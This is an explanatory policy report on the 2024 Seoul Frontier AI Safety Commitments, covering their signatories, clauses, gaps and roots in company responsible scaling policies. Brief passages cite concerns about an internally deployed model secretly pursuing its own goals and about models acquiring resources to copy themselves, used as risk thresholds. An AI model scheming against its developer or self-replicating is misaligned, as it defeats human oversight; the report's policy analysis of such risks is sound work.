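# The 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments: company self-regulation brokered by governments

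## What happened in Seoul in May 2024?

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, on 21 and 22 May 2024. On the first day, the two governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Commitments), a short set of voluntary, legally non-binding promises about the most serious risks of their most advanced models. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France was to hold in early 2025. In the framework, the company would explain how it assesses severe risks, at what point it would consider a risk intolerable, and what it would do then.

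### Between Bletchley Park and Paris

The Seoul summit was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. According to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration there, which called on developers to submit their most advanced models for safety testing. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a public body to build the state's own ability to examine such models. Britain renamed its institute (UK AISI) the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

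At Bletchley, four leading developers had also agreed to give UK AISI access to their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, a report from the first day in Seoul, cited a late April 2024 Politico story that said three of the four had yet to do so.

The organisers billed Seoul as a "mini summit". President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak chaired a video meeting of heads of government on 21 May, and ministers met in person the next day. IFOW, a British research institute that studies work, noted that companies sent legal representatives this time rather than their chief executives, and that civil society had very little presence. The companies' deadline was the French summit of 10 and 11 February 2025. France called it the AI Action Summit, and French officials told CSIS well in advance that safety would be only one of five topics.

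The two hosts wanted somewhat different things. Britain wanted to use Seoul to continue an initiative it had started. In *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the UK government press release that announced the Commitments, technology secretary Michelle Donelan spoke of capitalising on a "Bletchley Effect" and described Britain as a world leader on AI safety.

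In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit*, Yoon (2024) extended the agenda beyond safety to innovation and inclusivity, by which he meant that people should benefit from AI wherever they live and whatever they earn. He presented the summit as a step towards global digital norms, which he had already advocated at the UN General Assembly and the Sorbonne. He also promised a South Korean safety institute, which Asia Business Daily's *Korea to Launch AI Safety Research Institute Within the Year* connected with the country's wish to lead in the global AI race. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in its *Opening Remarks* to what was probably the forum that ran beside the summit, warned that a patchwork of regulations makes compliance harder for companies. At home, the government had struggled to get AI legislation passed before the summit, according to the Asia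 Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit*.

On the eve of the meeting, Yoon and Sunak published a joint newspaper article titled "Only global AI standards can stop a race to the bottom". The Japan Times (2024) quoted them as saying that "significant gaps still remain" in the governance of AI. *South Korea and Britain host AI summit with safety top of agenda* quoted their plan to ask companies "to do more to show how they assess and respond to risk". That is a fair description of what the companies then agreed to, but it is weak evidence that the request came first, since the text of the Commitments was presumably close to final when the article appeared. Despite the article's call for global standards, neither Yoon's speech nor the British announcement proposed a binding rule for companies.

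### The signatories

*AI Seoul Summit* (Jackson, 2024) groups the original sixteen companies by home country. Four more companies joined later. The British government added their names to its list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to MLex (2025), a regulatory news service.

| Home country | Original sixteen (21 May 2024) | Later additions (listed 7 February 2025) |
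|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| China | Zhipu.ai | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Where a company is based matters because the Commitments give a role to its "home government", the government of the country where it has its headquarters. Nine of the original sixteen companies were American and two were South Korean. None were British, although Britain did as much as anyone to arrange the deal. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, has its offices in London, but its parent company is in California. Britain could still have regulated what foreign companies sell to British customers, but it was asking for promises from companies whose main regulator would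 be another government.

Zhipu.ai drew attention at the time as the only Chinese company on the first list. The UK government announced that 27 nations had undertaken on 22 May to develop shared risk thresholds of their own, and Jackson noted that China was not among them, although it took part in the summit. Two other Seoul documents are easy to confuse with the Commitments. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces a general statement by the leaders of ten countries and the European Union, which no company signed. In the separate Seoul AI Business Pledge, fourteen South Korean and international firms promised to develop AI responsibly.

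### Some terms

The Commitments define *frontier AI* as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones, according to the text preserved in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. Because the standard changes as the most advanced models improve, a model that counts as frontier AI one year may be well behind the leaders the next. A company can also be a signatory without having a frontier model.

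*Model weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers and can often remove its safeguards, so theft of the weights is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A *mitigation* is any measure that lowers a risk, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or securing its weights against theft.

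A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on how it will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. It usually centers on rules that tie a finding about the model to an action by the company. A hypothetical rule might read, "If our model can guide a person with no scientific training through making a biological weapon, we will not release it until it reliably refuses to do so. If we cannot make the refusals reliable, we will stop developing the model." The ability named in the first sentence of that rule is a *capability threshold*. The Commitments ask companies to set an *intolerable-risk threshold*, the level at which a severe risk becomes unacceptable unless the company mitigates it. Companies may express that level in terms of what the model can do.

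Under *regulation*, the state makes the rule and can compel people to follow it. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI 'kill switch'*, gave an American example from the same period, President Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to make AI companies share safety test results with the government. Under *self-regulation*, companies write the rules, apply them and judge for themselves whether they have complied. OpenAI did this in 2023 when it adopted its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks.

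The Commitments fall in between, and *brokered self-regulation* is a reasonable name for them. Two governments brought the companies together around one text, set a deadline and announced the result. The companies kept the right to set their own thresholds and to decide whether a model had crossed them, and neither government took any power to punish a company that did nothing. These facts are undisputed, but it is harder to establish how much the governments contributed.

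### How the governments presented it

The British press release opened with the claim that the two governments had "secured commitment" from the sixteen companies. Sunak called the agreement a world first because so many leading companies from so many places had accepted the same safety commitments, and he said it set a precedent for global standards. The release most emphasized the promise that, in extreme cases, a company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

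Lee Jong-ho, South Korea's science minister, described the Commitments differently from the UK, his country's co-host, on the day they were announced. His statement said they were "established by global AI companies in collaboration with the governments" of the two countries, which presents the companies as having written the Commitments and the governments as their partners. The difference may not mean much, since the phrase comes from a press release and may have been translated.

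The release also carried some two dozen endorsements, and those from companies suggest that the promises were newer to some than to others. Anna Makanju of OpenAI welcomed a step towards "broader implementation" of practices like her company's existing Preparedness Framework. David Zapolsky of Amazon called the commitments the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, thanked the hosts, Britain and South Korea, for their leadership in developing a framework. The government allowed for this difference in its own summary, writing that companies would publish safety frameworks "where they have not done so already".

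Several of the outside experts quoted in the release treated the deal as a beginning. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety commissioned at Bletchley, welcomed it but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, said the Commitments helped lay the foundation for domestic regulation. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory rules, and whether voluntary ones were enough given the trouble over the Bletchley testing pledge. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

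### How critics received it

Much of the press focused on the promise to stop. Sloan, writing for Fortune, called it a "kill switch", though it was a policy of halting development under conditions that nobody had yet specified. He noted that the agreement had no legal weight, defined no thresholds and did not cover companies that had not joined. Joseph Thacker, an engineer at the security company AppOmni, told Jackson that he had seen no mention of consequences. Geoffrey Cain, policy director of the Tech Integrity Project, told The Washington Times (2024) that voluntary pledges would not solve a problem of this size.

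The Commitments were announced days after OpenAI confirmed that it had disbanded its team on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, as The Star's *16 top AI firms make new safety commitments at Seoul summit* noted. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop told Computer Weekly that this was a complete contradiction. The Commitments did not require such a team, so disbanding it did not breach them, but it showed how quickly a company could reverse a voluntary safety measure.

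A deeper criticism was that companies were setting their own rules. Fran Bennett, interim director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, thought it problematic that companies should decide both what is dangerous and what to do about it. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, her colleague Matt Davies drew a contrast with medicines. Governments first set a high bar for entry to the market and gave regulators the power to keep products off it, and detailed standards came later. Companies had to negotiate because the regulator could refuse them. In a voluntary system, he argued, companies hold the leverage because they can walk away. He warned that if governments wait too long to take powers of their own, industry may already have written most of the rules, and governments may lack the means to reshape them. Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected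 by Data called self-regulation a classic tactic powerful industries use to stave off mandatory regulation.

Davies and Hendrycks in effect made opposite predictions. Hendrycks's view implied that legislators could build on a voluntary text, while Davies's implied that they would be stuck with the industry's terms. Nobody could have known in May 2024 which was right. Not everyone outside the companies wanted the state to take over. Moles was unimpressed by the pledges, but he trusted politicians even less to regulate problems they did not fully understand. He said he would rather hear company leaders state publicly and explicitly what they were going to do.

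### Two readings of the deal

On one reading, the two states produced these safeguards. Companies that had no safety framework now had a reason to write one, because they faced a deadline and an international audience. In a further release that supports this reading, the UK government said that developers would take input from governments and AI safety institutes when setting their thresholds, although the Commitments themselves ask for input from home governments only "as appropriate".

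On the other reading, the states provided a public platform for something the companies were already doing. The following January, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted Seoul among "industry-led efforts" to put safeguards in place. The document's classification is also ambiguous. The UK government's website lists *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) under "Guidance", as if it were advice from the state, while AGORA classes it as a proposal from a private-sector company.

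The readings can be compatible, because the sixteen companies started from different positions. OpenAI had a framework before the Seoul summit, so the summit cannot be why it wrote one. Whether the summit prompted a company that had published nothing by May 2024 to act is an open question, which depends on what the company later published and whether it would have done so without being asked.

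## What did the companies promise, and what did they leave open?

The Commitments are about a thousand words long. The preamble contains the promise to publish a safety framework, and eight numbered paragraphs follow under three "outcomes". Footnotes define frontier AI, home governments and thresholds.

### The preamble

In the preamble, the companies promise to develop and deploy their frontier models responsibly, in line with the numbered paragraphs, and to show how they have done so by publishing a safety framework before the French summit. Publication is the only promise with a date, and it is the easiest to check because anyone can look for the document.

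The companies separately affirm that they will implement "current best practices". These include red-teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased model weights, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images. Seven of the original sixteen companies had already agreed to much of this in voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023, which *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes. The UK government said the Seoul text built on those commitments.

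The best practices have no deadline, and a company need not cover them in its framework. Labelling AI-generated images, for example, is one of the practices, but it does not help a company produce its framework. Some of the practices have little to do with severe risk. The last is a promise to build frontier AI that helps with "the world's greatest challenges", which most of the companies would presumably have said they were doing even without the commitments.

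### The eight paragraphs

Outcome 1 is about managing risk. Under paragraph I, companies will assess their models' risks across the whole lifecycle, including before deployment, but before and during training only "as appropriate". Under paragraph II, they will set thresholds for intolerable risk and check whether a model has crossed one or is getting close. Under paragraph III, they will explain how they choose and apply mitigations, including security for unreleased weights. The word "unreleased" accommodates companies such as Meta, which gives away the weights of its Llama models. Paragraph IV covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold. Under paragraph V, companies will keep investing in their ability to meet these commitments and take account of new standards and research.

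Outcome 2, on accountability, consists of a single paragraph, numbered VI. In it, the companies promise to follow paragraphs I to V, keep their internal governance under review, and assign staff and resources to the work. The paragraph does not mention anyone outside the company to whom it must answer.

Outcome 3 is transparency. In paragraph VII, the companies promise to report publicly, with exceptions, on how they carry out the earlier paragraphs. In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the companies' safety frameworks and whether the companies follow them.

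Paragraph II says that companies "will" set thresholds and assess whether a model has breached them. It says they "should" take input from trusted actors, explain how they arrived at the thresholds, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. A company that published a threshold with no explanation or example could therefore argue that it had kept its firm commitments and fallen short only on the recommendations. It's hard to know whether the drafters meant the difference between "will" and "should" to matter that much.

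### The promise to stop

The strongest clause, which the British government emphasised, comes at the end of paragraph IV. Each company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot keep the risks below its thresholds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment that puts preventing an emergency ahead of commercial pressure to deploy. That is a fair description of the wording. The promise covers development as well as release, so a company could not comply by keeping a dangerous model off the market while continuing to train it.

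However, each company sets its own threshold, and how much the promise restricts a company depends on where that threshold is. A company that chose a very high one could make the promise sincerely and never have to act on it.

The preamble further loosens the promise to stop, which is in paragraph IV. Because the science is changing, the companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes may evolve, provided they explain the change and their reasons in public. A company could therefore argue that the promise is part of its approach, which may change, and that only the outcomes are fixed. The wording also supports the opposing reading, that a company may change how it carries out the eight paragraphs but may not drop one.

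This flexibility is reasonable. Tests and safeguards that looked sensible in May 2024 were likely to become outdated quickly, and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto praised the Commitments in the British press release for allowing change as the field evolves. The duty to give reasons should also make it visible when a company weakens its commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is more critical of voluntary commitments like these, arguing that companies revise them unilaterally and that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the market gives the others a reason to follow. The Seoul text lets a company make changes without anyone's agreement and without announcing them in advance.

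Other phrases limit what outsiders can expect. "As appropriate" occurs four times, and three of those concern a role for outsiders: external evaluations, a home government's input on thresholds, and the private sharing of information. The company decides what is appropriate, because nobody else has that job. Paragraph VIII is weaker still. Companies need only explain how, "if at all", they involve outsiders, so a company could comply fully by saying that it involves no one.

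The exception in paragraph VII, which Computer Weekly pointed out on the day, lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". This is narrower than a blanket exemption for trade secrets, because a company has to weigh its own loss against the public's gain and should still give the withheld detail to trusted actors such as its home government. But the company makes this judgment itself, and it has an obvious interest in the outcome.

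In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve frameworks that companies published after Seoul. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even for steps as serious as pausing development. The researchers, most of them at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, accept that this wording may be pragmatic when the technology is so uncertain. But it gives outsiders little basis for judging whether a company kept its word.

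### A worked example

Suppose a company called Alder is training a new model. Alder's framework sets a threshold for biological weapons. The risk becomes intolerable, unless mitigated, once a model can help someone with an ordinary biology degree make a weapon that could kill thousands of people.

Under paragraph II, Alder set that threshold itself and didn't need anyone's approval. It was expected to take advice from trusted actors, and from its home government if it thought that appropriate. It was also expected to explain why it chose a biology degree rather than a doctorate, and thousands of deaths rather than hundreds.

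Partway through training, Alder runs a trial. Biology graduates who use the model do much better on test problems than graduates who have only the internet. Alder's staff must now decide whether "much better" means that the model has reached the threshold. Another company might conclude from the same results that the model fell just short. If Alder's staff decide that the model has reached the threshold, no clause requires them to tell a government that week, although paragraph VII suggests sharing the details at some stage.

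Alder can continue the project after crossing the threshold, because the threshold marks a risk that is intolerable only "unless adequately mitigated". It therefore turns to mitigations under paragraph III, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, adding a filter that blocks harmful answers, and tightening security around the weights. Alder decides which of these measures to use and how far to take them.

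Paragraph IV is awkward to apply to this example, because Alder may carry on only if it assesses that the residual risk "would stay below the thresholds", but its threshold describes what the model can do. Neither a filter nor better security changes that. Alder has broken no rule, since the footnote on thresholds lets companies define them by capability, by estimated risk or in several other ways. To apply paragraph IV, though, it has to translate its threshold into a judgement about risk, based on how likely someone is to get past the safeguards and how much harm could follow.

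This problem is common, because most early frameworks defined their thresholds by capabilities. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) explains that companies treat a capability level as a proxy for the risk a model would pose without protective measures. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls this proxy imperfect. If expert testers got past Alder's refusals in two attempts out of a hundred, the Commitments would provide no way to decide whether that rate was low enough.

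If Alder decides that it is too many, its promise to stop bars it from releasing the model or developing it further. It is unclear what Alder should do with the half-trained model. It might delete the weights, or lock them away in case better safeguards are developed. Alder might also rewrite the threshold and publish its reasons. Paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds", which counts against changing a threshold once a model has reached it, but no sentence forbids doing so.

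| Step | Paragraph | Who judges | Part for outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | II | Alder | Trusted actors should give input, including the home government "as appropriate" |
| Deciding whether the model has reached it | I and II | Alder | Alder should consider external evaluations "as appropriate" |
| Choosing mitigations | III | Alder | None stated |
| Deciding whether the residual risk is low enough | IV | Alder | None stated |
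| Stopping | IV | Alder | None stated |

The Commitments that Britain brokered were looser about how to define thresholds than the advice it had given companies seven months earlier. Pistillo quotes that advice, *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, which the British technology ministry published in October 2023. The ministry recommended that companies define thresholds through "specific, testable observations", so that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met one. To meet that standard, Alder would have needed to write down the trial, and the score that counted as a breach, before it ran the test. The closest equivalent in the Commitments is a line in a footnote: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The footnote does not specify who should be able to assess this.

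### What is missing

The Commitments do not define "severe" risk. Raman and colleagues, who work on AI policy at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that without a common definition or scale anyone setting thresholds starts from "an incomplete premise". In their own draft of November 2024 they counted only dangerous capabilities that malicious users might exploit, but by February 2025 they had added harms such as discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had concentrated on weapons, cyber attacks and models that act autonomously, and a signatory could defend either their list or the one from Raman and colleagues.

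There is also no common threshold. The nations that agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds had so far only "set the ambition" of drafting proposals, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Paragraph II advised that thresholds should align with relevant international agreements, but there was very little for companies to align them with. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said in the British press release that thresholds needed to be interoperable. Without interoperable thresholds, two companies could test equally capable models, reach opposite decisions, and both be in compliance.

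Under the commitments, no body receives the frameworks, checks them or follows up. Governments have only advisory roles, and these go to the companies' home governments, so the two hosts gained no role by arranging the deal. There is also no penalty for breaking the commitments. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues describe SB 53, a later Californian law under which a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework. What would count as a violation remains legally unclear, but the law shows that a state can attach a penalty to rules that companies write for themselves, so letting companies choose their thresholds in Seoul did not require leaving out a penalty.

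Another gap concerns *internal deployment*, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. A company might use an unreleased model to write code or to help build the next model. Stix and colleagues argue that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, and that this use appears to be ungoverned. They worry in particular about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while doing AI research for the company.

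The Commitments do not mention internal use, but they may still cover it, depending on the meaning of "deploy", which the drafters did not define. If giving a model to one's own engineers counts as deploying it, paragraph I requires a risk assessment first. Otherwise, the company has only the looser duty to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate". Stix and colleagues examined more than twenty passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union and found that "deploy" could usually mean more than public or commercial release. The phrase "across the AI lifecycle" in paragraph I also supports the broad reading, but nobody could overrule a company that preferred the narrow one.

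*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found limited oversight of internal use in binding laws too, including the EU's AI Act and SB 53, so this gap can't fairly be blamed only on the commitments being voluntary. The paper traces the problem to an assumption borrowed from product safety, that the danger begins when a product reaches the market.

### What to disclose before training

The duty to assess risks before and during training is among the vaguest in the document. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, tried to make it concrete by reading it together with the promise of transparency in paragraph VII. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed that before a large training run a company could disclose:

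- when training will start and end
- how much computing power it will use
- what is in the training data, for example how much of it is biological sequence data
- how capable the company expects the model to be, and whether it will approach a threshold
- how the company will watch for surprises during training
- where the computers are, who owns them and what powers them
- what security protects the work
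- who will test the model, with what resources and for how many weeks

Part of the argument for advance notice is that governments had often learned of a powerful new model from the company's own announcement. With earlier warning, a body such as UK AISI could have testers ready when training finished. Outsiders could also check the items against one another. Computing power, data and training time together roughly predict how capable a model will be, so outsiders would have reason to question a forecast of modest capabilities from an enormous training run. Later, anyone could compare the testing that took place with the testing the company had announced.

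Belfield argues that the burden of disclosure should be small, since a company planning such an expensive project already has all this information. Where disclosure might help an attacker, the company can tell the public only whether it considers its security sufficient and give the details to its home government. Belfield also points out that the largest computing sites are becoming hard to hide, which weakens the objection that their location is too sensitive to disclose.

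Commercial secrecy is a harder problem, because training dates, computing power, data and expected capability could all help a competitor. For each, Belfield sets out the harm to the company and the benefit to society, then concludes that the two must be weighed. That is an accurate account of paragraph VII, under which a company could publish none of the four and still claim to have done the weighing. Firmer duties existed at the time, including reporting requirements under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025.

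### Signatories behind the frontier

The Commitments leave unclear whether a signatory whose best model is a year behind the leaders must still publish a safety framework. According to a footnote, references to models and systems "pertain to frontier AI models or systems only", and a frontier model must match or exceed the most advanced ones. On a literal reading, paragraphs I to VIII would not apply to anything that company makes.

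Birch probably has to publish a framework. It could argue otherwise, because the purpose of the framework is to demonstrate how a company has developed its frontier models responsibly, and Birch has none. But the named organisations promised unconditionally to publish, and the British press release said that the companies "will each publish" frameworks. Thresholds also have to exist before a model reaches them, so waiting until Birch catches up would defeat the purpose. A short document could be enough, as long as Birch explained how it would recognise that it had reached the frontier and what it would do then.

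A deeper flaw in the definition is that a model can fall behind the frontier and still be just as dangerous. Suppose Alder's model crosses the biological-weapons threshold this year, and in two years Birch has a model with the same ability that is by then well behind the best. Birch's model would help the same biology graduate just as much, but the Commitments would not cover it. Read literally, they would even stop covering Alder's own model once competitors had overtaken it, though customers might still be using it every day. Pistillo observed in January 2025 that some sets of capabilities were already getting easier and cheaper to produce, citing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost under $6 million to train and outscored leading American models on several tests.

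Some signatories interpreted the commitments in their own way. Cohere (2025) published a framework and linked it to its Seoul commitments, but said that it was "not focused on speculative risks" and would concentrate on the practical problems of business customers. Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, but METR, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced models, did not count this summary as a framework for severe risks in its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

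## Where did the idea of a published safety framework come from?

METR, the non-profit that left IBM's summary out of its index, also did much to invent the safety framework. In 2023, under the name ARC Evals, it was promoting what it called a *responsible scaling policy*. Anthropic published the first one that September, and by the time of the Seoul summit OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar documents. The British government had also recommended the approach in a paper. Most of the Seoul text has a close match in one of these sources.

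### The concept

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, a week before *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by ARC Evals (now METR), explained the concept. But Anthropic wrote that it had designed the policy in the spirit of ARC Evals' work, and thanked the group for its advice. METR credited much of the content to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre to which ARC Evals then belonged.

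"Scaling" here means building models that are more capable than earlier ones. In a responsible scaling policy, a company states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying or scaling until those protections improve. METR wanted a good policy to cover:

- *limits*: which observations about a model would show that it is unsafe to continue
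- *protections*: which safeguards the company needs in order to contain the risk
- *evaluation*: how the company will catch early signs of a dangerous ability
- *response*: whether the company is prepared to pause if it cannot improve its protections quickly
- *accountability*: how outsiders can check that the company is following the policy, and how it avoids rushed or secretive changes

METR illustrated this with biological weapons. If a model could help a would-be terrorist make one, its developer would have to prevent all users, including its own staff, from getting that help, and secure the model's weights against theft. A developer that could not prevent this misuse would have to keep the model out of use, even internally. If its security was too weak to prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as best it could and build no more models with that ability until its security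 improved.

METR thought such policies should appeal both to people who want a moratorium on AI development and to people who think it is too early to worry. Development stops only if tests find dangerous abilities, so each side should expect the outcome it thinks is right. This argument depends heavily on the tests, and METR acknowledged that the science behind them was very new. A test that missed a dangerous ability would let development continue while reassuring everyone.

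Another worry was that cautious companies would slow down while reckless ones rushed ahead. METR suggested an exception that would let a company keep scaling if it thought the risk from its competitors was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and the state that its own scaling was no longer safe. The Commitments contain no such exception, so their promise to stop is, as written, stricter than the one METR proposed.

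METR designed these policies for labs rather than governments. It described them as a step that "safety-concerned labs could take themselves", and it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. METR revised this passage on 26 October 2023, after readers worried that people would see the policies as a substitute for regulation. It hoped that regulators would later draw on the companies' experience and hire some of the people who had gained it.

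### Three first versions

Anthropic (2023) built its policy around AI safety levels (ASLs), which it modelled loosely on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for models that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. By a catastrophe, Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, because any help the model gave with biological weapons was too unreliable to matter much. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help.

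Anthropic would test for the next level every time a model's *effective compute* quadrupled, even in the middle of training. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards for better training methods. Anthropic set its tests to trigger early, with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute. A model that fell just short of triggering one test would therefore have at most two-thirds of the effective compute needed to become dangerous by the next. This works only if Anthropic judged the margin correctly, which is difficult for abilities that no model has yet shown.

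Eight months before Seoul, Anthropic had written down what it would do if a half-trained model triggered a safety test, a question the Commitments leave open. If the protections for the next safety level were ready, it would apply them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one, update the policy and resume. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the protections were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them.

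OpenAI published its version, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023 and acknowledged earlier responsible scaling policies. The framework rated models from low to critical in four categories: cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. A model would count as high risk for weapons if, for example, it gave meaningful help to someone whose only training was an introductory university biology course.

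OpenAI planned to rate each model twice, once without safeguards and once with them. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower in every category, and would develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. The rating without safeguards would determine how tightly OpenAI had to guard the model's weights. It would repeat the tests as often as needed, including whenever effective compute more than doubled. Rating models twice on one scale lets a company make the comparison that paragraph IV of the Commitments requires.

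OpenAI's framework was unfinished. The company called the risk levels speculative, and the sample scorecard had "X%" where the test results would go. An internal advisory group would make recommendations, but the chief executive or a delegate would make the decisions and could do so without the group. Only the board could reverse those decisions.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) presented it as a way to manage future risks from advanced models. The company worked out how a model could contribute to severe harm, then set its thresholds at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so, which it called "critical capability levels". One of these, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), is a model's ability to acquire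 resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware.

According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, there were seven such levels. Google DeepMind would test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* described graded measures for securing the weights and controlling how people use a model. METR counted it among the policies that set conditions for halting development. But when a model triggered a warning test, Google DeepMind mainly committed to drawing up a response plan, whereas Anthropic had already listed the measures it would need and promised to pause without them.

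The three companies also differed over which safeguards a single dangerous capability should trigger. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI rated capabilities individually, while Anthropic's levels assessed models more broadly. Under Anthropic's policy, a model that reached ASL-3 for misuse alone would need the full set of ASL-3 protections. The Commitments allow both approaches. Rating capabilities individually lets a company match each safeguard to a particular danger, but it leaves outsiders with more thresholds to track.

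### What Britain asked for before Bletchley

In September 2023, technology secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies. The UK government asked about nine subjects, six of which leading companies had already covered in their White House commitments that July. The first on its list, "responsible capability scaling", was a near copy of METR's term. The government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* named six companies that had published their policies by 27 October: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The government also lists a reply from Inflection AI.

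On the same day, the UK government published its own advice, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023). The section on responsible capability scaling recommended that companies assess risks, set thresholds in advance, decide what protections each threshold would require, and prepare to pause if those protections were not ready. Officials presented the whole paper as a "potential menu" for a few leading companies and said they were not mandating any combination of practices. They had compiled it from what companies were already doing and what researchers had proposed.

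So the government recommended an idea that had come largely from outside it, although the influence may have run both ways. Anthropic credited both ARC Evals and emerging policy proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. In its reply on the subject, *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company welcomed the British government's support for such policies and said that it would like every frontier developer to adopt one. It then wrote that "this motivated the publication" of its own policy, but "this" could refer to the government's support or to Anthropic's own belief in the idea.

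Donelan sent her request at some point in September. According to Anthropic's *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries*, the company answered it in a letter of 5 October. Anthropic had published its policy on 19 September, which could have been before or after the request. Even if the request came first, a policy of that length was probably well under way when it arrived.

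### How good were the replies?

*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (2023), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, compared the six companies' replies with the government's advice. The fifteen researchers counted 42 recommended practices and, for each practice, gave a company two points if it clearly met it, one if it possibly did and none if it failed. At least two people checked every score.

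| Company | Share of available points |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% |
| Microsoft | 75% |
| OpenAI | 74% |
| Amazon | 58% |
| Meta | 48% |

These scores are a poor measure of which companies had a safety framework, because each practice counted equally. A company could earn as much for labelling AI-generated images as for setting a risk threshold. Microsoft scored 75% even though its answer on responsible capability scaling only referred to a policy that OpenAI had not finished. The reviewers also scored what companies wrote, which may have differed from what the companies did.

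By October 2023, the companies behind all three early frameworks had either published one or said that something like it was coming. Only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Google DeepMind told the government that it was still preparing its approach. OpenAI described its coming Preparedness Framework and named the risks it would cover, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues noted that it had not yet made clear whether it would set thresholds in advance or prepare to pause. The framework OpenAI published in December did include thresholds and limits on further development.

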